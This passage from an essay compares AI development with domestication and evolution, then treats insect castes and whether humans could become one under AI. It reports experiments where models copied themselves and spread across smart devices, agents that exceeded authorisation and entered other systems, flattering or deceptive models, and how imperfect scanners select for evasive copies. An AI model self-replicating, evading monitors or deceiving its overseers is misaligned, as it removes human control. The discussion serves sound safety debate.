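They also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. Wild animals inherit from one or two parents and change by small steps that nobody planned. AI developers redesign large parts of a system at once, with some idea of the result, and companies borrow from one another, so the lines of descent are tangled. The more that intelligent agents steer the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild.

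Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also set aside the argument, known as instrumental convergence, that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. If that argument is right, AI could seek power without having evolved in the wild.

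Competition between companies might produce dangerous AI even if no company wanted it. Boudry and Friederich respond that competition in aviation went along with greater safety because passengers and regulators insisted on it. For example, the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers understand its workings poorly. Buyers can also only select against faults that they notice and dislike. Everyone can see a plane crash and knows which airline to blame, whereas the flattering version of GPT-4o pleased many of the people it misled.

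### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes.

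The breeder scenario is what Boudry and Friederich call domestication. The ecosystem scenario has small-scale working examples, such as Tierra, a computer world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites, but the programs were simple and never left the experimenters' machines.

The two groups disagree about how long breeders can stay in charge. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers have mostly selected for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect their ability to control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive them or escape.

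A standard result from breeding makes the disagreement more exact. When breeders change one trait by an amount R, a second trait changes by

Δc = b × R

where b is the slope that links the inherited parts of the two traits. Let R be the gain in a model's test scores and c be how easy the model is to control. For milk and gates b is about zero. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that for AI it is negative. In Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on the *PNAS* article, his counterexample is chess programs, which have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control.

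Chess is a weak test, because a chess program can only choose moves. A model that writes code and finds flaws in software is acquiring the skills it would need to escape a closed system, so b is probably negative for the ability to escape. It's much less clear that the inclination to escape grows with the ability, and Boudry's example is somewhat persuasive on that point. Breeders can also offset a negative b by selecting directly for controllability, if they can measure it.

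The other reason for pessimism is that, after an escape, any imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose ten million copies of a program are at large and a scanner removes 99.9 per cent of ordinary copies in each sweep, but ten copies carry a change that lets them evade it half the time. About 10,000 ordinary copies and five resistant ones survive the first sweep. If the survivors multiply back to ten million after each sweep, the third sweep removes only about 90 per cent of the copies, and more than 99 per cent of those left are resistant.

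This requires copies that differ from one another. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses have no source of variation, so the scanner would have no differences to select on. AI systems, by contrast, could rewrite their own code, take useful parts from elsewhere and pass on what they had learned. The institute's announcement adds that harm doesn't require superior intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without it, and an efficient replicator would sooner or later divert resources that people need.

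Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that humans must keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Their argument requires such strict control because partial control leads to resistance. This condition already fails in one respect, because some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), and anybody can then copy and alter the models without asking a central authority.

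The *PNAS* article uses this point against Boudry and Friederich. It argues that with open models, many users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting, which looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, while a platform that adopts its model selects for engagement and a criminal selects for skill at attack. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, since no central programme produced medieval crops or most kinds of dog. He adds that owners with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. He compares a model bred for engagement to a cigarette designed to be addictive, because in both cases the harm comes from a human aim.

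Boudry's answer is sound as a point about definitions, since a criminal who copies a model is still a person controlling its reproduction. It is less reassuring, because it leaves people exposed to whatever the worst-intentioned breeder wants, and central control would have to deal with that breeder as well as with the escaped program.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the programming problems used in the tests, and the test results largely determine which agents are picked for modification. He is right about the present design. But a small change would let the system choose its own tests, and the human part in selection would then shrink to deciding whether to keep it running.

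### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his criticism into a commentary for *PNAS*, arguing that the original article overstated how close the danger was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded on his own site. They disputed four points.

Müller and colleagues argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers of complex systems can judge only phenotypes, or observable traits, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this carries some risk but replies that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by looks and behaviour while knowing nothing of genes. Boudry and Friederich had already admitted that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous.

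AI differs from domesticated plants and animals in scale. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, testers who run 10,000 trials have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and 100 million uses will produce about 100 failures. A vicious dog bites the people near it, but a fault in a popular model is present in every copy from the first day. Unlike a crop plant, a capable model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

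Boudry contrasts apparent deception by language models with mimicry in moths. A moth whose wings mimic something else does not know that it is deceiving anyone, but the deception serves a real interest because genes for better mimicry leave more copies. He argues that a language model in use has no such interest, since its future spread does not depend on whether a deception works, and that when it appears to deceive, it is continuing a kind of story from its training data. Müller and colleagues answer that the origin of the deception hardly matters. Deception gives a system leverage over people, which might help it acquire further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation.

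Boudry's denial of any stake is too strong. Developers train models on users' approval and keep the versions that people prefer, so a model that misleads its users pleasantly can have more successors than a blunt one. The experiment with simulated users by Williams, Carroll and colleagues worked this way. Boudry is more convincing when he says that developers normally select against deception once they find it, and that none of this shows that a model has purposes of its own. Boudry and Friederich also object that an AI would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it were already selfish, so the theory of the deceiving AI assumes what it should explain. This objection works against an account based on evolution alone, but training could accidentally produce the first selfish tendency.

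They disagree more sharply about the precautionary principle. Müller and colleagues quote the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The range of expert opinion includes the collapse of human society, so they consider acting on the worst outcome in that range the only acceptable course. Boudry replies that the principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He cites the opposition to nuclear power, which kept dirtier fuels in use, and several countries' suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic over a risk of blood clots, which the disease itself caused more often.

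The Rio wording calls for cost-effective measures, so it does take costs into account. Müller and colleagues go further than their own quotation by basing the decision on the worst case. Boudry grants that something like the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle" may apply to harms that are both terrible and irreversible, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. In practice, both sides agree on this narrow rule but differ over wider ones, such as whether to restrict research on self-improving systems or the publication of model weights.

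### How near uncontrolled copying is

In the original article, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues answered that he had misread the comparison. They meant that scientists knew before the pandemic the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped them all in advance and expects feral AI to be just as hard to foresee.

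Müller and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that replication is near. In one from 2025, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. In the other, from 2026, models broke into other computers and installed copies there. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that neither result came about through evolution. The experiments show that models can copy themselves, but the ecosystem scenario would also need copies that survive unaided, vary and compete.

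Further evidence came in October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported tests of whether AI could spread through poorly secured household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters completed many of the steps but could not reliably complete the full sequence. Stronger models completed it after the researchers removed some security barriers. Anthropic stated that no fully autonomous replicator exists today, but that small models could become able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* cautions that the experiments do not show such replication happening in the real world.

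Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes copies of a small model that could read notes left by earlier copies. Their success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. The experiment did not show the copies evolving goals, and Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation would take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to appear. That may be so, but copies that inherit notes can become better at spreading within a few generations, and a program that spreads well can do damage without any drives.

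Anthropic expects such a replicator to grow slowly. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* gives a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove about 21 per cent of them each day to keep the total from growing. If it doubled every day, they would have to remove half. Boudry thinks that AI will probably go feral at some point, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race like that between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting down feral AI. This seems the more likely outcome for a slow replicator, though cheap television boxes are among the machines that people defend least.

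In 2026 AI companies also disclosed incidents in which their agents exceeded their authorisation and, in some cases, entered other organisations' computer systems. The incidents show that developers cannot rely on their models to obey, but a disobedient animal is still domesticated if people decide whether it breeds. The equivalent for AI is control over copying, which the incidents do not show humans have lost.

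### Measuring the approach to a lineage

The distinction between breeder and ecosystem is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell which one a given system belongs to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would look at a model together with the tools and memory around it. It would check for five properties:

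1. The system can replicate or start new instances of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other modifications persist and pass to later versions.
3. It has ways to vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models.
4. Something selects among the variants, whether test scores, market success, user engagement or the ability to evade removal.
5. It has access to an outside environment, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

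A chatbot whose maker updates it twice a year has the second and fourth items on the list to some extent, but people carry out every step. An agent that keeps its own notes, rewrites its own instructions and can rent computers has most of the list without their help. Rana and Singh suggest that developers of high-impact systems keep records of descent that cover prompts, memory, tools and merged models, much as breeders keep pedigrees. They also propose fixed conditions for release. A system could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, its variants would carry signatures that the developer could revoke, and it would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

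These are more practical than a demand for absolute control, though they are mostly prohibitions, not numerical thresholds. Rana and Singh do not specify how much variation or persistence is too much. One possible measure, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of further copies each copy makes without human approval. If it is above one, the population grows by itself. Pedigrees also bind only developers who agree to keep them, so a person who alters an openly published model at home would leave no record.

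### Whether both sides can be domesticated

The *PNAS* article asks who was controlling whom when humans bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry and Friederich had discussed the same idea with cocker spaniels. People breed these dogs to have floppy ears because they like the look, and it adds nothing to say that the dogs' genes produce the ears to manipulate people into copying them. Boudry applies the same reasoning to the beet and the cannabis.

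He is right about spaniels, but the comparison fits AI less well because a spaniel cannot argue with its owner. People choose among AI models partly by taste, and models can shift opinions and habits, as the experiments on writing assistants and flattery found. If this year's model changes what users approve of, and developers select next year's model for approval, this year's model has helped set the standard for choosing its successor. Developers would still control every act of copying, but their control would matter less because the model had partly shaped the preferences they were serving.

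Something similar can happen inside the companies, where developers already use language models to grade the answers of other models. Boudry and Friederich consider a future in which advanced AI plans its own evolution, and point out that such selection would involve foresight and so would not be blind. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that a self-directed AI would come to resemble a wild animal, but humans would not be domesticating it either.

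Under Boudry and Friederich's test, AI is domesticated and people are not. Under Lord and colleagues' test of dependence, both could be domesticated at once, because AI already needs people to supply its chips and power, and people may come to need an economy that AI runs.

Inherited change in humans would take far longer. *Pan-Evo* suggests that if AI took over mental tasks, selection might stop maintaining the parts of the brain that used to perform them, but that it could take thousands of generations for those parts to change much. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) mentions joint evolution of people and machines as one way a real major transition might come about, but doubts that present trends in AI amount to one.

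Humans are also not a single party. The people who decide which models to copy work for a few companies, and the people whose habits the models shape are mostly those companies' customers. Open Forum notes that a tamed AI would serve humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine". Developers could therefore keep AI thoroughly domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test while their customers became steadily less able to manage without it.

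## Sterile workers and whether humans could become a caste

No other species owns a bee or ant colony, and its workers are mostly the queen's daughters. People who compare humans with these workers imagine a society whose members have fixed working roles while someone or something else decides who has children. AI could organise such a society, or a few people could use AI to run it.

*Discrete but variable structure of animal societies leads to the false perception* lists three features of eusocial societies: generations overlap, members care for the young together, and many members breed little or never. Some birds and mammals, including the naked mole-rat, have all three. But permanently sterile workers seem to exist only among insects, so a human caste of this kind would have no close precedent among vertebrates.

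### Why a worker raises her mother's offspring

Darwin at first feared that sterile workers would be fatal to his theory, since a worker without offspring cannot pass on whatever makes her a good worker. But her relatives carry copies of her genes, so selection can favor helping them. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as rb > c (relatedness times benefit must exceed cost), so the benefit must be larger for more distant kin. If a helper gives up one offspring, her help must give a full sibling more than two extra offspring, a half-sibling more than four, or a first cousin more than eight.

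In ants, bees and wasps, relatedness works differently than in humans because males develop from unfertilized eggs and have no father. A father has only one set of genes and gives all of it to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share everything that came from their father and, on average, half of what came from their mother, so their relatedness is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. A worker's brother has nothing from her father, so her relatedness to him is ½ × ½ = ¼. Averaged over equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her relatedness to siblings is ½, the same as to her own offspring. A worker whose mother mated once therefore loses nothing by raising a sibling instead of an offspring, and selection favors helping if her help adds slightly more young to the colony than she could raise alone.

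Raising siblings instead of offspring is a worse exchange for a worker when the queen has mated with several males. With k equally successful fathers, a worker's average relatedness is ¼ + 1/(2k) to her sisters, and ¼ + 1/(4k) to all her siblings if sisters and brothers are equally common.

| Fathers (k) | Relatedness to sisters | Relatedness to siblings on average | Extra siblings needed for each offspring given up |
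|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.375 | more than 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | more than 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.275 | more than 1.8 |

Honeybee queens mate with ten or more males, which puts their workers in the last row of the table, yet these workers work as hard as any insect. A honeybee worker cannot mate or found a colony alone, so she no longer has the alternative that the table assumes. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* treats irreversible bodily commitment to the helper's role as the most important threshold in such a transition. After that threshold, workers cannot leave, even though the terms can get much worse.

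### Whether the first workers had one father

If this arithmetic is right, worker castes should have arisen in families with a single father. In 2008 William Hughes, Benjamin Oldroyd, Madeleine Beekman and Francis Ratnieks tested that prediction by placing mating records for 267 social species on a family tree and inferring how their ancestors probably mated. In all eight lineages they examined, the ancestral females mated with one male. Frequent multiple mating, as in honeybees, evolved later.

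*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* argues that finding single mating at all eight origins of worker castes is weaker evidence than it seems that single mating helped them evolve. If nearly all the ancestral species mated once, social or not, single mating would appear at every origin whether or not it mattered, and so would fatherless males. To show that single mating helped, one would need to find that worker castes arose more often in lineages with it than in lineages without it.

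That comparison may be impossible. In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, Boomsma (2025) defends the single-mating hypothesis against a model in which mothers produce helpers by underfeeding some of their young. He argues that multiple mating is at most a rare exception in the living groups of bees and wasps most relevant to the question. This counts against the rival model, but it also leaves few counterexamples to learn from.

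Mathematical models disagree about whether helping evolves more easily when females mate only once. In the simulations in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs, 2011), helping often spread faster when females mated several times, because a more varied brood was more likely to contain at least one helper. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (Davies and Gardner, 2018) reworked an earlier analysis that had found no consistent effect of single mating. It allowed for genes that make workers partly sterile, and found that single mating does promote the evolution of sterile workers. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* combines a model with measurements from the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. Helping could in principle evolve with two or even three fathers if colonies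 were productive enough, but at the productivity measured in the wasps it could spread only with one. Single mating probably made the first workers much more likely to evolve without being strictly necessary.

### When workers police one another

In most species, workers have lost the ability to mate but still have working ovaries. They can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into sons. A worker is related by ½ to her own sons and by ¼ to the queen's sons, so selection favours workers that lay.

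Whether she should tolerate the sons of other workers depends on how many fathers the colony has. Another worker's son gets half of his mother's genes, so her relatedness to him is half her relatedness to his mother:

½ × (¼ + 1/(2k)) = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

Replacing such an egg with one of the queen's raises her relatedness to the colony's males when

1/8 + 1/(4k) < ¼, that is, when k > 2.

If all the workers in a colony have the same father, a worker's relatedness is 0.375 to another worker's son and 0.25 to the queen's son, so she does better to leave the other worker's egg alone. With two fathers, the values are equal. With ten, which matches the measured relatedness of 0.30 among honeybee workers, they are 0.15 and 0.25, and she gains by eating the egg. Each honeybee worker would therefore gain by laying eggs herself and by stopping the others from doing so. Because workers do stop one another,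 only about one male honeybee in a thousand is a worker's son.

Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, observed policing directly in eight wild nests that they kept in a laboratory. They removed the eggs from each nest's lowest comb and filmed it for 16 hours to see who laid each new egg and what happened to it. Workers laid about half of the male eggs. Within 16 hours 91 per cent of the workers' eggs were gone, half of them in the first 40 minutes, while 96 per cent of the queen's eggs remained. The queen and the workers each did about half of the killing. They also stopped roughly one in five of the workers' attempts to lay by seizing the worker. Only about a tenth of the species' adult males are workers' sons.

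The derivation does not predict this result. Tree wasp queens usually mate once, and with an effective number of 1.15 fathers, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is about 0.34, well above her relatedness to a brother. Wenseleers and colleagues suggest that policing may be favoured for other reasons. Laying workers do little useful work, and eating male eggs early shifts the colony towards sisters with little waste. Some of the attacks look like rivalry, since in five cases the attacker had just laid an egg herself.

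Studies disagree on how much of policing relatedness explains. In 2004 researchers at the University of Lausanne compared 50 species and found no link between the queen's number of mates and the rarity of workers' sons. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a summary of their work, presents colony efficiency as the better explanation. Two years later, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared about 90 species and did find a link. *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006), a news report on this comparison, describes a hundredfold difference in how often colonies rear workers' sons. Teaching slides from the University of Sussex put the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance at one in ten billion. The larger comparison is strong evidence that relatedness matters, but the tree wasp suggests that other factors matter too.

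Workers can also escape policing. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* describes a colony whose queen had effectively mated 3.5 times, so the workers should have policed one another's egg-laying. Yet workers had mothered 12 of its 18 males. A possible explanation is that this ant's nests have many small rooms with a few workers in each, where an egg-layer may go unnoticed, though one colony is limited evidence.

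### Restraint under threat

Eating eggs might do more than remove them. If an egg is almost certain to die, laying it is a waste of effort, and selection should favour workers that do not try. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, tested this in nine species of wasp and the honeybee, the only species for which all the necessary measurements existed. They dissected workers to see which had active ovaries, and measured policing by how much worse workers' eggs survived than the queen's. Six of the ten species show the pattern:

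| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

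In species where policing works better, fewer workers prepare to lay eggs. The correlation across the ten species is −0.94, and it remains after controlling for shared ancestry. A honeybee worker's egg survives about 1.6 per cent as well as the queen's, so under Hamilton's rule it is worth about 0.016 × ½ = 0.008 to her, compared with 0.25 for a brother. She therefore does better by working if her labour lets the colony raise one extra brother for every 31 eggs she might have laid.

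In colonies with a queen, the most closely related workers lay most, the opposite of what we would expect if kinship alone held them back. Once the queen dies and policing stops, fewer workers lay when they are more closely related. Kinship explains part of workers' willingness to forgo offspring, and the threat of losing their eggs explains much of the rest.

Ten species, nine of them wasps, is a small sample, and some third factor could explain the correlation. The jump from 0.07 to 36 per cent in honeybees is more striking because it happens within one species, but policing is not all that changes when a queen dies. The colony also loses her scent and its source of new workers.

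### The queen's scent

Queens of many species give off chemicals that keep workers' ovaries inactive. Biologists have long disagreed over whether these chemicals are signals, which workers respond to because the information benefits them, or a means of control, which acts on workers much like a drug, against their interests.

In 1993, Laurent Keller and Peter Nonacs argued that a queen's scent signals her fertility to workers rather than forcing them to be sterile. If a chemical reduced the number of gene copies that workers passed on, selection would favour workers that ignored it. Queens would then need a new chemical, workers would become resistant to that too, and related species should end up with very different scents. A signal that a healthy queen is laying would not start this cycle, because workers benefit from raising her young while she is fertile and from laying their own eggs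 once she fails.

In 2014 Annette Van Oystaeyen and colleagues reported that similar waxy compounds on the queen's body suppress workers' ovaries in a wasp, a bumblebee and a desert ant, whose lineages separated more than 100 million years ago. This long stability fits the idea that the compounds are a signal. Other researchers then found no effect in a second bumblebee species, so the compounds may be less universal than the first report implied.

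The two explanations overlap, because a worker who responds to the scent is responding to accurate information about her colony, including the threat that other workers or the queen will eat her eggs. In small colonies, the queen also coerces workers directly. Tree wasp queens, for example, bit or grappled with egg-laying workers and ate their eggs. A queen with 50,000 workers could not do that, and honeybee queens don't, so workers do the policing in very large colonies.

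### Simpler workers in larger colonies

In a 2001 review based mostly on ants, Carl Anderson and the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea argued that as colonies become larger and more integrated, the individual worker tends to become simpler and able to do less on her own. A worker in a small colony may hunt, nurse, dig and, if the queen dies, breed, while one in a large colony may spend her life on a few tasks with a body specialized for them.

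McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, uses "complexity drain" for the general tendency of selection on a larger whole to remove parts that its members no longer use. The free-living single-celled organism *Pedinella* has tentacles, two kinds of flagellum and compartments for food and water, among other structures. A skin cell in an animal has far fewer, since the bloodstream brings its food and it does not need to travel. Leaf-cutter ants of the genus *Atta* have four castes, while *Amblyopone* ants have none. Workers of some ant species have no ovaries.

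The 2001 paper reviewed many separate observations rather than running a single statistical test, and the trend towards simpler workers in larger colonies has exceptions. Honeybee colonies are among the larger insect societies, but their workers keep their ovaries, change jobs as they age and learn the positions of flowers over several kilometres.

Caste is also determined early in life. A honeybee larva that could have become a queen becomes a worker if the nurses feed her a worker's diet. By adulthood she has a worker's body, so she does not refuse the role. If humans ever had something like a caste, the comparable stage would be childhood, and schooling would be an obvious way to create it.

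### Three views of a human colony

Rainey thinks a union of people and AI devices is quite feasible, but he regards a human version of the beehive as "an infinitely remote possibility". He does describe how a government might try to create one. It would assign people to groups, allow them to have children only within their group, and forbid them to move. Groups that met a target would split in two and replace groups that failed. Selection among groups would then work like a plant breeder's selection for as long as someone enforced the rules.

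Rainey sees almost no chance that the arrangement would sustain itself. Members of a group would vary genetically, and those who evaded a costly rule would tend to leave more children than those who obeyed it. The exception would be a group in which one lineage did all the breeding. The others would then be close kin, conflict among them would shrink, and selection among groups would gradually turn them into something like body cells. He calls that prospect "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people now living.

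Rainey finds it hard to envisage outside enforcement lasting for generations, and his argument depends partly on this. AI might make such enforcement easier to sustain. Human regimes change when leaders die, officials lose conviction or soldiers refuse to fire, whereas software can apply the same rule for as long as it has power and maintenance. That would remove a practical obstacle to Rainey's enforced groups, but it would not give anyone, or any AI system, a reason to want them.

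Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, hypothesizes that human society may already be in a transition, following a sequence of changes similar to the one multicellular bodies and insect colonies went through. He traces three measures over 12,000 years. The largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to about 40,000 in Uruk in Mesopotamia, then to tens of millions in the Persian Empire and over a billion in modern China. The number of occupations rose from between two and four among hunter-gatherers to several hundred in the Roman Empire and 5,412 on an American government list. He judges that since the first cities, hardly any small group has been able to leave its society and live in complete independence.

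His method favours that answer to some extent. He recorded a society's size only when it set a new record, so the recorded size could never fall, and he had no data on how often groups broke away in the distant past. He offers some tests. If he is right, the state should regulate its members more, meet more of their needs and win a growing share of its court cases against individuals, while climate should affect population less and less. Ordinary growth in wealth and government would also produce the first two changes, so they would be weak evidence of a transition.

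The largest difference, as Carmel himself points out, is that human societies have grown to billions without dividing into members that breed and members that do not. In bodies and insect colonies, that division is the first specialization, and it appears in groups of hundreds. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* adds that people may depend completely on one another without their society becoming something that reproduces, and argues that applying the theory to human societies at all is a mistake.

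McShea gives four reasons for doubt:

1. People belong to too many groups at once. A person may be part of a family, a tennis club, a workplace and a nation, and these cut across one another, so selection has no clearly bounded unit to act on.
2. Societies mostly persist or grow and, as Rainey also argued, seldom produce offspring societies. Selection needs many offspring to try out variants if it is to build anything as complex as a caste system.
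3. Human specialization is mostly a matter of behaviour and often reversible. A firefighter can become a pianist, but a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. Almost any small group of people that includes some women could also found a new population.
4. Human bodies have not lost parts in the way that cells in animals have. A person can survive alone in the wild, which no human cell can do.

He admits that the evidence for all four reasons is impressionistic, and he takes no firm position on whether human societies have become individuals by some other route. The third and fourth reasons are the strongest because anyone can check them against ordinary life.

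### No kinship with machines

AI systems and people share no genes inherited from a common ancestor, so r in Hamilton's rule is zero and rb > c cannot hold for any real cost, however much the AI gains. Selection could not make people forgo children for an AI system in the way that it made worker ants forgo offspring. Relatedness is also close to zero among people who are not close relatives, so a sterile class serving strangers would not evolve through kinship either.

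The remaining possibilities are enforcement, in which someone punishes or prevents reproduction, and design, in which someone alters people through drugs, genes or upbringing so that they don't seek it. Neither needs natural selection, and enforcement has many human precedents. Several imperial courts employed eunuchs for centuries and recruited new ones in each generation. China limited most urban couples to one child for about 35 years. During India's state of emergency in the 1970s, officials sterilized millions of people, many of them under pressure. Romania did the opposite in 1966, banning most abortions to raise the birth rate.

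Enforcement without kinship would also be less stable than it is in insects. A honeybee worker whose eggs die still passes on copies of her genes through the queen's young. The University of Sussex says of the workers, "They are not working as slaves." A person whom a regime prevented from having children would get no comparable benefit and would have strong reason to resist, so the system would need force or deception for as long as it lasted.

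### Low birth rates are not a caste

Worldwide, women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and a little over two by 2024. South Korea's rate in 2024 was about 0.75. Replacing a generation takes roughly 2.1 children per woman, so a rate that low would make each generation about 36 per cent as large as the one before.

Low human fertility differs from a worker caste in almost every respect. In an insect colony, a few members breed for the rest, whereas parenthood in low-fertility countries is still spread over most of the population. Sterile workers help their colony raise more young, while low human fertility means fewer children are born. People without children also do not usually spend their lives raising the children of a breeding class. Many choose to have few or no children, and others would like more but cannot afford them or have not found a partner. The second group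 has a real grievance, but it concerns housing, wages and childcare more than control by a colony.

AI cannot have caused most of the decline in birth rates, because nearly all of it came before chatbots existed. AI companions might lower birth rates further, because someone content with an artificial partner may look less hard for a human one, but this is still a guess. Lonely people may also be likelier to use companions, so a survey that found fewer couples among users would not show whether the companions were the cause. Better evidence would come from following similar users and non-users for years, or from giving randomly chosen volunteers access, and counting relationships and births as well as reported feelings. Companion apps have been popular for too short a time to show up in completed family sizes, which demographers measure when women reach their late forties.

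Whether humans resemble a sterile caste depends more on who controls reproduction than on the number of births. If an AI system allocated housing or fertility treatment so that only approved people could realistically have children, this would resemble the policing of worker reproduction in insect colonies, even if the birth rate were high. The comparison would not apply to a population that shrank because people freely chose to have few children.

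### What a quiet colony can conceal

In the ten species that Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared, the fewest workers tried to lay eggs where policing was most effective. Judged by the number of attempts, honeybee workers would have seemed the most contented, yet many of them activate their ovaries when the queen dies. Similarly, few complaints, appeals or protests under an AI-run administration could mean that people are satisfied, or that they have learned that objecting is useless. To find out which, alignment researchers would have to look at how people behave when the pressure is removed.

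Insects also police one another without a commander. Governments and companies that wanted to suppress dissent have usually needed many people to watch and report on others, and some of those people refuse. AI could do much of the watching and could also help neighbours report each other. A colony's police succeed only where they can find an egg and tell who laid it, which is presumably why scattered nest rooms protected the red honey ant's workers. Private communication and more than one source of income may protect people in a similar way. An AI system could erode these protections without having hostile aims. For example, a system trained to keep an organisation running smoothly might treat disagreement as a fault to remove.

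The third concern, and perhaps the most immediate, is that people's roles could narrow. If AI systems coordinate work, employers may find it cheapest to give each person one step that machines do badly and train them only for that. The worker stays physically capable of other things, so McShea's third reason for doubt still applies. But retraining takes time and money, and people have little chance to practise other skills if the economy no longer offers broad jobs. AI could also broaden roles, since a person with a capable assistant may take on work that used to need a specialist.

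The comparison with sterile workers is misleading about who is in charge. The queen of a large colony lays eggs and gives hardly any orders, so an AI that directed people's work would have no counterpart in the hive. In Rainey and Hochberg's scenario, AI coordinates and humans reproduce, so the humans would in one sense be the queen.

The analogy also leaves out why natural selection favoured the workers' sacrifice. Ants and bees evolved their division of labour in families where a worker's loss was a close relative's gain. A society of people under AI would have the division of labour without that kinship. The thousands of copies of one AI model would more likely resemble a colony of sisters, since they are far more alike than any two bees. But this likeness is limited, because training, not shared descent, determines whether the copies cooperate.

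## Why some transition theorists call such fates benign

Some theorists of evolution disagree that losing independence is itself a harm, which people usually assume when they fear that humans could end up like mitochondria, livestock or worker ants. Hochberg, who wrote the 2025 article on humans and AI with Rainey, said in the press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" from an evolutionary perspective. In many of life's great transitions, the parts lost their autonomy, but the transitions eventually produced more complex and stable forms of organisation.

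Rainey agrees in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that the parts progressively lost autonomy in every known transition. He takes this as a warning, while Hochberg finds it reassuring, and more biological evidence would not settle their disagreement.

Hochberg's phrase "not necessarily threatening" leaves room for a threat, and the same press release warns that AI evolving by natural selection could become uncontrollable. "Not anomalous" is true, but it doesn't show that such a fate is benign, since extinction isn't anomalous either, and more than 99 per cent of the species that ever lived are extinct. Hochberg also co-wrote *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which calls human–AI thinking a promising frontier. It describes a much milder kind of union, a closely coupled pair called the "humanbot", in which the person and the AI remain distinct agents.

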